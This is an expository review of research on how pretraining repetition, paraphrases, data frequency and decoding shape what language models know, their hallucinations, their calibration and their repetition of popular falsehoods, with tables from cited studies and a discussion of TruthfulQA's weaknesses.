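Unlike a birth date, a scientific method or a legal ruling can be explained in ways that go well beyond rewording. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of material in 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which present the same knowledge as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. Each version of the training included the same number of tokens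 about the documents, so more views meant fewer repeats of the original.

In the test closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the training of a seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 model for 100 steps, then gave it multiple-choice questions. Some asked for facts stated in the documents and others for conclusions that follow from them:

| Text added to the training | Stated facts | Inferences |
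|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The original, nine paraphrases and views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on views did best on both kinds of question, although it never trained on the documents and the views contained the tested phrases less often. It was worse at recitation, giving the original endings of sentences adapted closely from the documents about a seventh of the probability that the model trained on repeated originals did. In the main experiments, the benefit of views was small or absent in a one-billion-weight model and grew with model size up to 32 billion weights.

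Paraphrases added almost nothing to plain repetition here, which seems to contradict the biography experiment. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. With small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the same document improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse. Paraphrases delayed that collapse. With large batches, each update included more unrelated text, which seems to prevent the collapse even without paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues, who found that paraphrases made factual learning worse, used 2,048. The studies also tested different kinds of knowledge, so batch size may not fully explain the difference.

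A model doesn't need much expertise to write useful views. Lee and colleagues measured how much some of their generators knew about the documents' subjects, and the one that knew least produced the views that were most effective for training. A blog post generated from a paper adds no evidence that the paper is right, yet such posts improved the model's grasp of the paper's claims more than extra copies of the paper did.

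### What copies cost the rest of the model

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small pool that they repeated. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million weights predicted new text about as well as a model half its size trained without the repetition.

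Repeating a larger pool a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny pool thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks in between because the pool is then small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity. Copying was damaged most. Models trained with 3% repeated data performed like models a third of their size on a test that repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times, although their general performance matched that of models at most 15% smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Memorising a lot of text therefore seems to make a model worse at using patterns in the text in front of it.

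Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the small ones had far more text per weight than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* corrects for this by scaling the training text with the model, at 20 tokens per weight in its main runs, and also measures the damage in wasted computation. Harm still peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, which varied with model size, from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million weights to about 155 for one with 344 million. At its worst, repetition raised the larger model's loss by only a few percent. But lowering loss takes a lot of computation, and a model trained without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. For the smallest model, the figure was 81%.

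The study also reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so the effect isn't peculiar to language models. Its estimates of lost computation are less certain because they rest on a curve fitted to six runs. Repeating the whole corpus is less harmful, and earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes did almost no harm. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the penalty for further passes grows faster than the number of passes, and is steeper for larger models and smaller corpora. All of these studies measure how well a model predicts new text, which repetition could worsen whether the repeated passages were true, false or meaningless.

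### When a paraphrase acts as a copy

Exact copies are easy to define, but what else counts as repetition may depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English web documents into Chinese, French and German. For each document and its translation, they computed the gradient, the change that training on that text would make to the weights, and measured how similar the two gradients were in direction. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, because the gradients mostly reflected the language. In stronger models, the gradients of translations were consistently more alike than those of unrelated documents. The similarity also grew during training, and grew sooner in larger models.

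Kazdan and colleagues derive a rough formula for how much independent information such a corpus provides. If $n$ passages express $K$ equally common meanings, the effective number of passages is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0, if passages with the same meaning have unrelated gradients, to 1, if their gradients are identical. Take 1,000 passages that express 100 meanings. For a weak model with $\rho = 0.1$, they are worth about 500 independent passages. For a strong one with $\rho = 0.9$, they are worth about 100, one for each meaning.

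Larger models also train on larger corpora, where passages have closer matches. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million documents from an educational web corpus and measured the average similarity between a document and its nearest neighbour. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, this similarity rose much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a synthetic corpus, the faster rise began at a tenth of that sample size.

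If this is right, paraphrases are a form of repetition for a large model. A claim that appears in a thousand wordings and five languages could push the weights in much the same direction every time. The evidence is indirect, though. Kazdan and colleagues tested translations and small distortions of the text rather than paraphrases, although a paraphrase shares more words with the original than a Chinese translation does. Their training runs used exact copies as a stand-in, because the models they trained were too small to recognise shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases do little to help a model memorise a string, but they used small models and studied memory of the string rather than the claim.

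None of these experiments tested whether copies or paraphrases do more to make a claim settled. The biography and capital experiments used invented facts with no competing claims. The researchers checked whether a model could produce a fact, but did not then argue against it or train the model on the opposite. A direct test would train one model on a thousand copies of "The bridge opened in 1931" and another on a thousand paraphrases, add the same few passages for 1932 to both training sets, and compare how readily each model stops giving 1931 as the date.

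Existing results conflict on how the outcome would change with model size. The gradients suggest that copies and paraphrases would have increasingly similar effects in larger models. But Lee and colleagues found that, with small batches, paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion weights and slightly harmed a model with 1 billion.

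## Confidence in rare facts and in popular errors

Repetition affects how much probability a model gives its answers, as well as whether they are right. When a fact is missing from the training data, a model tends to spread its probability over many possible answers and may produce a different wrong one each time. When the data strongly associate a subject with a wrong answer, the model can give that answer every time, with high confidence. A mathematical proof supports the claim about rare facts, while the evidence for the claim about popular errors comes from correlations and a few controlled experiments.

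### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers usually sort its answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the group's average confidence. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right half the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4.

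The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the model's confidence. *Popular but Wrong* compared three methods on questions about films, songs and basketball players. For token probability, the researchers averaged the probabilities the model had given to the tokens of its answer. For agreement, they sampled up to ten more answers and had another model judge how consistent they were. For stated confidence, they asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly. Averaged over six models, the results were:

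| Method | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.765 | 0.356 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.317 | 0.150 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.371 |

Token probability is probably high partly because it is averaged over all the tokens in the name. Once a model has produced "Christopher", it may give "Nolan" a probability near 1, even if someone else directed the film.

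Confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Token probability scored 0.839 in this comparison, so it ranked answers fairly well despite being much too high overall.

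### Why rare facts lead to guesses

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining creates pressure towards them even if the training text contains no errors. They revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument applies to base models, which have not been through post-training.

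The proof starts by linking two tasks, producing valid text and recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Mix valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, with an equal number of errors chosen at random. Then use the model to sort the mixture, labelling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If this procedure mislabels a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the mixture (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

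$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling a text. If the procedure accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorting error. The procedure can also reject valid texts because the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training data, and most of the ones it produces will be false because there are far more possible errors than valid texts.

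The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Pretraining should make this difference small. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling the rest would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

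This inequality applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the sorting procedure is wrong at least half the time on average. The model's error rate must be at least roughly twice the procedure's, and therefore at least roughly the share of birthday questions whose answers are missing from the data.

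That share can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, now known as the Good-Turing estimate. Take one example out of the training data at random and ask whether the fact it states appears anywhere else in the data. It doesn't if the fact occurred exactly once. The share of examples that state a fact seen only once, the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next example will state something new. Combining these steps, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability,

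$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies).

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are the only statement of that person's birthday, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of better-known people, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall below 8%.

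A model can be right about all 20 million people with one mention each and still have an error rate close to 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that does this. It remembers every birthday in its training data and picks a random date for everyone else, but about a fifth of new questions concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. Real models should do worse because they also fail to recall many facts that appeared once. The 20% figure assumes that people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text, so a quiz only about obscure people would produce far more errors.

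### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only facts that nothing else in the data helps to predict. It also assumes error-free training text, questions that resemble the training examples, and a single way of writing each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors where these three assumptions fail. Capitals of countries all appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative, which is consistent with models rarely getting them wrong. Models have often invented academic references, even though publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store such records, so rarity is not the only cause of hallucinations.

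A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. A program that looked up answers in a table and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would have a large $\delta$, because it would abstain where the training text gives an answer. So a base model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't fix this, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does. Later training can change how often the model abstains, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

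A language model may sound certain when it guesses at a fact it doesn't know, even though it assigns the guess a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers couldn't have told that the model was guessing, which became clear only when repeating the question produced different dates.

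*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models that choose each item in a list based on the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and the number of times statements repeated was varied. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to 50%. This increase was smaller than the increase in the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, as the bound allows.

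They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and repeated about 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The repetition made the models overconfident in the repeated facts, which left less probability for invented ones. The models became less calibrated but more truthful, although part of the reduction may have come from their stating the repeated facts more often, since hallucination was measured on statements they generated freely.

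### When the wrong answer is the popular one

*Popular but Wrong* examined errors that models make with high confidence. The researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. Because they had no access to the training data, they measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about it, and its association with the question's subject by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

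Roughly 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the set of questions. The table gives the range of this share across the open models. The other two columns give partial correlations for wrong answers only, from every model with enough right answers to analyse. A partial correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise together after removing the influence of the study's other popularity measures.

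| Questions | Wrong answer more popular than the right one | Correlation of confidence with co-occurrence | Correlation of confidence with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 48 to 64% | 0.18 to 0.50 | -0.11 to 0.31 |
| Songs | 44 to 60% | 0.14 to 0.66 | -0.01 to 0.21 |
| Basketball | 69 to 79% | -0.10 to 0.04 | -0.10 to 0.10 |

The shares for films and songs don't clearly show a preference for popular answers, because shuffling the right answers at random among the questions would make the wrong answer the more popular one about half the time. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were typically obscure, with pages in a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right directors. Only the basketball results show a clear preference for popular answers. The models got most of those questions wrong, and ChatGPT repeatedly named the same well-known cities in its wrong answers.

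The pattern is reversed for confidence. On questions about films and songs, every model was more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appeared alongside the subject, such as a film's producer in place of its director. This link disappeared on questions about basketball players' birthplaces. The researchers attribute this to Wikipedia articles so rarely mentioning a player together with a city that the counts hardly varied. The models were still confident about the birthplaces, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an average confidence of 0.79 while getting 4% of them right.

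The correlation between co-occurrence and confidence in wrong answers was no weaker in the two larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest. For film directors, it was 0.195 with 7 billion weights, 0.219 with 14 billion and 0.229 with 32 billion. For songs, it was 0.221, 0.253 and 0.237. These models span a narrow range of sizes within one family, so much larger models could behave differently.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. On questions it had not seen, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. A network given only the model's confidence reached an ECE of 0.052 by learning how much to discount it, so most of the improvement in calibration did not come from popularity. Popularity was more useful for telling right answers from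 wrong ones. Adding co-occurrence raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, and the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong rose from 77% to 83%.

Co-occurrence with the subject helped because right answers appear alongside it much more often than wrong ones do. Co-occurrence is therefore generally good evidence for an answer, though it also raises a model's confidence in some errors. The study can't establish that frequency in training caused either effect, because it found only correlations and used Wikipedia counts as a stand-in for training frequency.

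### Associations and shortcuts

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested cause and effect by controlling the training data. They invented 20,000 people with biographies much like Allen-Zhu and Li's. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined a detail, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the detail was random. They trained small models on half of the people and tested standard methods of detecting hallucinations, some based on the model's confidence and others on its internal state. Several worked well when $\rho$ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. The same happened when they added the invented people to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

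Unlike the birthday theorem's setting, this experiment gives the model a clue to the missing fact, the surname. Without a clue, a model asked for a birth city has to spread its guesses over every possible city. At $\rho = 0.9$, it can guess the city that goes with the surname and be right about nine times in ten, so a confidence of 0.9 would be well calibrated. About one answer in ten is still false, and the model's confidence doesn't distinguish it from the others. The training data repeated the surname pattern without repeating any false claim, and the model applied that pattern to people whose details it had never seen.

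Wang and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that any learner that generalises well will pick up such patterns. A learner that only memorises its examples makes errors that are easy to detect, but it can predict almost nothing about new cases.

They also looked for the effect in larger models, using SimpleQA questions. For each question, they measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the subject and those that mention the model's answer. When the overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stated higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently across ten attempts. Some of that extra confidence may be justified, since answers with more overlap are also right more often. But when they tested methods of detecting false answers on two open models, most methods did barely better than chance on the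 20% of questions with the most overlap.

A strong association can also override facts that a model can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The paper's example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because text about relativity mentions him so often. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

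The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the scientist pairs, but still chose the wrong person for 19% of those pairs. More reasoning cut its overall error rate from 24% to 6%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, so the models could usually compare the facts when given them.

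Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to the frequency of competing associations in pretraining. In their theory, the odds of the wrong answer follow the ratio of the two associations' frequencies, provided that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between them. This is a strong assumption for questions whose last sentence rules out one of the candidates. They also didn't measure the frequencies in the training data. They measured fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. If frequency is the cause, the errors must depend on how often a particular award, post or field appears with a particular person, rather than on how often the person appears.

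*When the Wrong Key Wins* gives evidence that a strong association between a phrase and a person does harm mainly when it conflicts with other evidence in the question. Blanking out a single phrase in the questions about scientists, such as the name of an award, could sharply change which candidate the model preferred. Strong associations were about as common behind right answers as behind wrong ones, but pairs of phrases favoured different candidates more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

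### How much post-training changes

Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% when $L = 3$.

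Kalai and colleagues showed how strong this incentive is with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and counted the model as abstaining if the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply the following shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
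| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The method removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The results also roughly show how many errors are unstable guesses and how many are consistent. About a third of GPT-5's errors survived the check, as did two-thirds of the errors from Claude, which had already abstained on about a third of the questions. Two guesses can agree by chance, so not all of the surviving errors are confident ones, but asking again would not have exposed them.

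At least one leading model now guesses far less than its predecessor did. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a score that penalises guessing. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model doesn't get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. If both models got 60 questions in 100 right, the number of wrong answers would fall from about 37 to about 20.

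Such a large fall with so little gain in accuracy suggests that how often a model guesses depends more on how its developers train it than on how much it can recall. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate, either. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, from September, a MiniCPM model with a billion weights had the lowest rate, 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

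These rates count unstable guesses and confident errors together. Training a model to abstain may work less well on the confident errors. Wang and colleagues trained their small models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in the training data. The more strongly surnames predicted personal details, the less often the models abstained when asked about other unknown people. Their recall of people they had trained on also got worse. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

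## What a model learns when its training data disagree

Training data often contain conflicting answers to the same question, each stated many times. If the answers fit a prompt equally well, pretraining pushes the model towards frequency matching, in which each answer's probability equals its share of the passages. The program that turns those probabilities into text can then produce the majority answer far more often than its share, sometimes every time. An answer found in a minority of the passages can still be the most probable if the other passages disagree with one another, or if the prompt resembles the kind of text in which that answer is common.

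### From a 60% share to a certain answer

Suppose that 60% of the passages that complete a prompt say A and 40% say B, and treat each answer as a single token. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss on these passages is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

If 60% of the passages state claim A and 40% state claim B, a model that gives A probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1 - p)$. This is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$, 0.673 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.984 at $p = 0.9$. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, and raising $p$ further adds more loss on the B passages than it removes on the A passages. A model that minimizes this loss therefore gives the majority claim a probability equal to its share of the passages.

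Decoding, the step that picks a token from the probabilities, can change this. Most decoding programs have a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P_T(A) = \frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so A's chance becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

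| A's share of the passages | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |

Greedy decoding is one way a majority claim gains more than its share. Everyone who asks the question gets answer A, even if only 51% of the passages support it and 49% support B. The model still gives B a probability of 49%, but readers can't see that from the answers alone.

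*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model with justified confidence above 50% in an answer is right most often if it gives that answer every time. If A has a 60% chance of being true and B has a 40% chance, always answering A is right 60% of the time. Answering A in 60% of cases and B in the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the likelier answer becomes harmful when the 60% reflects copying or fashion rather than evidence.

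Greedy decoding can also pick an answer that most passages don't give, as long as it has the largest share. If 40% of passages give answer A and six other answers have 10% each, it produces A every time. A majority answer can lose, because greedy decoding compares tokens rather than claims. If 60% of passages give A but are split evenly between two ways of beginning it, each first token has 30%, and the first token of B wins with 40%.

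### Correct and incorrect mathematics in equal amounts

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers when incorrect ones are just as common. Each of 5,000 computer-generated mathematical problems appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a solution containing an error. In one corpus the errors were random, such as $6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 11$. In another they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab + c$. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each corpus.

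Researchers usually compare such answers in pairs, by counting how often a model finds the correct solution more probable than a wrong one. This method is biased when errors can take many forms. A model that can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear might give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution would then win every comparison, although the model had only matched frequencies. Krestnikov instead listed every error the program could have made on a problem and calculated

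$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The last column of the table covers only problems whose correct and false solutions were the same length, because models tend to give shorter text a higher probability.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors: correct solution wins the pair | Random errors: share of correct solution | Consistent errors: share of correct solution |
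|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution a share 9 percentage points higher than frequency matching would. The pairwise figure exceeds 50% by about 37 points, so it overstates the preference roughly fourfold. The smaller models' low shares don't show that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-weight model on similar problems with no false rule, the correct solution's share was still only 64%, because a model that small gives some probability to solutions it has never seen. On a second corpus, in which correct and incorrect solutions came from different problems, the share was 57.6% with 12 million weights and 59.4% with 86 million.

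Consistent errors produced no preference for correct solutions. The correct rule and the false rule both let the model predict a solution from the problem, and the loss has no term that distinguishes them. Random errors can't be predicted, so the model spreads probability over many possible ones. Larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion weights, showed the same contrast on problems they had not trained on. Correct solutions had a share of 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against consistent ones.

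Consistency protected most of the false rules in these experiments. The exception was a rule that added a constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. With that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the model with 86 million weights and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

In another condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error. In the larger models, the correct solution's share of the probability then fell to 43 to 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the error used in training, and the remaining probability went to other errors. The drop may therefore reflect only lower confidence in the arithmetic, rather than a preference for predictable errors.

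### What happens when one side has the majority

Krestnikov also varied how common the consistent false rule was in the smallest model's training data. The model preferred the false solution in 53% of pairs when correct and false solutions were equally common, 72% when false solutions made up 60% of the data, 85% when they made up 70%, and 90% when they made up 80%.

These percentages are the share of problems on which the model preferred the false solution, so they don't show that the model turned a 60% share of the training data into a 72% probability. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would assign the false solution a probability of about 0.6 on every problem and so prefer it in nearly 100% of pairs. The small model preferred it in only 72%, which means that it matched frequencies unevenly and ranked the correct solution first on the other 28% of problems. The false rule allows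 only one wrong solution to each problem, so the bias from multiple errors doesn't affect these figures. They show that a consistent falsehood with a modest majority usually ranks first, which is what matters for greedy decoding.

Wrong passages have much less influence when their errors are random. In a corpus with four different errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%. The 86-million-weight model gave it 36%, and ranked it above an individual error in 76% of pairs. A model can therefore favor a correct solution even when wrong passages far outnumber correct ones, if the wrong passages disagree with one another.

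The difference also appeared when models wrote solutions with greedy decoding. The 86-million-weight model trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% when the errors were consistent. Greedy decoding explains part of this gap, because when errors are scattered, the correct solution can be the most likely one even if its total probability hasn't grown.

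Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper, which argued that training compresses data, so a model should prefer truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. One supporting experiment mixed several false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48% when all the possible errors were counted. In the other experiment, a false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants, and the correct solution's share again did not rise. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models prefer truth at every size and that they favour consistent errors over correct solutions. These results had arisen because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Compression remains the paper's motivation, but the paper has no evidence that it causes the preference for truth.

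The experiments have other limits. Almost all the evidence comes from one family of generated mathematics problems, and the largest models trained on less than half of their corpus. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights showed barely any preference for correct solutions, so the result may depend on the model's design. In one test on natural text, Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". Given original and altered versions of new paragraphs, the models preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs. Real falsehoods, though, rarely replace a fact everywhere and usually conflict with other things in the data.

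### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* is the best-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods from natural text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and superstition, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training data. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Vague answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful.

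Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Frequency matching can explain this trend. A larger model learns the common answer better, and greedy decoding, which the study used, then gives that answer every time. The form of the questions was probably not the main problem, because larger models did better on questions of the same form that didn't involve misconceptions.

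Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA by writing questions that some people would get wrong, discarding those that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly, and using what they had learned to write more. The benchmark is therefore not a representative sample of misconceptions. They also didn't count how often each false answer appeared in the training data. The results show that models repeated many popular falsehoods, but not how much more common than the truth a falsehood must be before a model repeats it.

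Developers and researchers still use TruthfulQA widely, but the 2025 post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reported that larger models no longer do worse on it, even before post-training, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performed close to the human level. Post-trained models did much better than base models of similar general ability. So frequency in pretraining data no longer determines the answers to these questions, if it ever did.

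TruthfulQA scores have also become hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a version with two options per question, but in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still identify correct answers with 68.9% accuracy using six features of the answers' wording, such as length and the number of negative words. Negative words were the most useful feature, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. They removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, which left 476 of 790. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of the questions online, so models may have trained on them.

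### Switching between what is true and what sounds true

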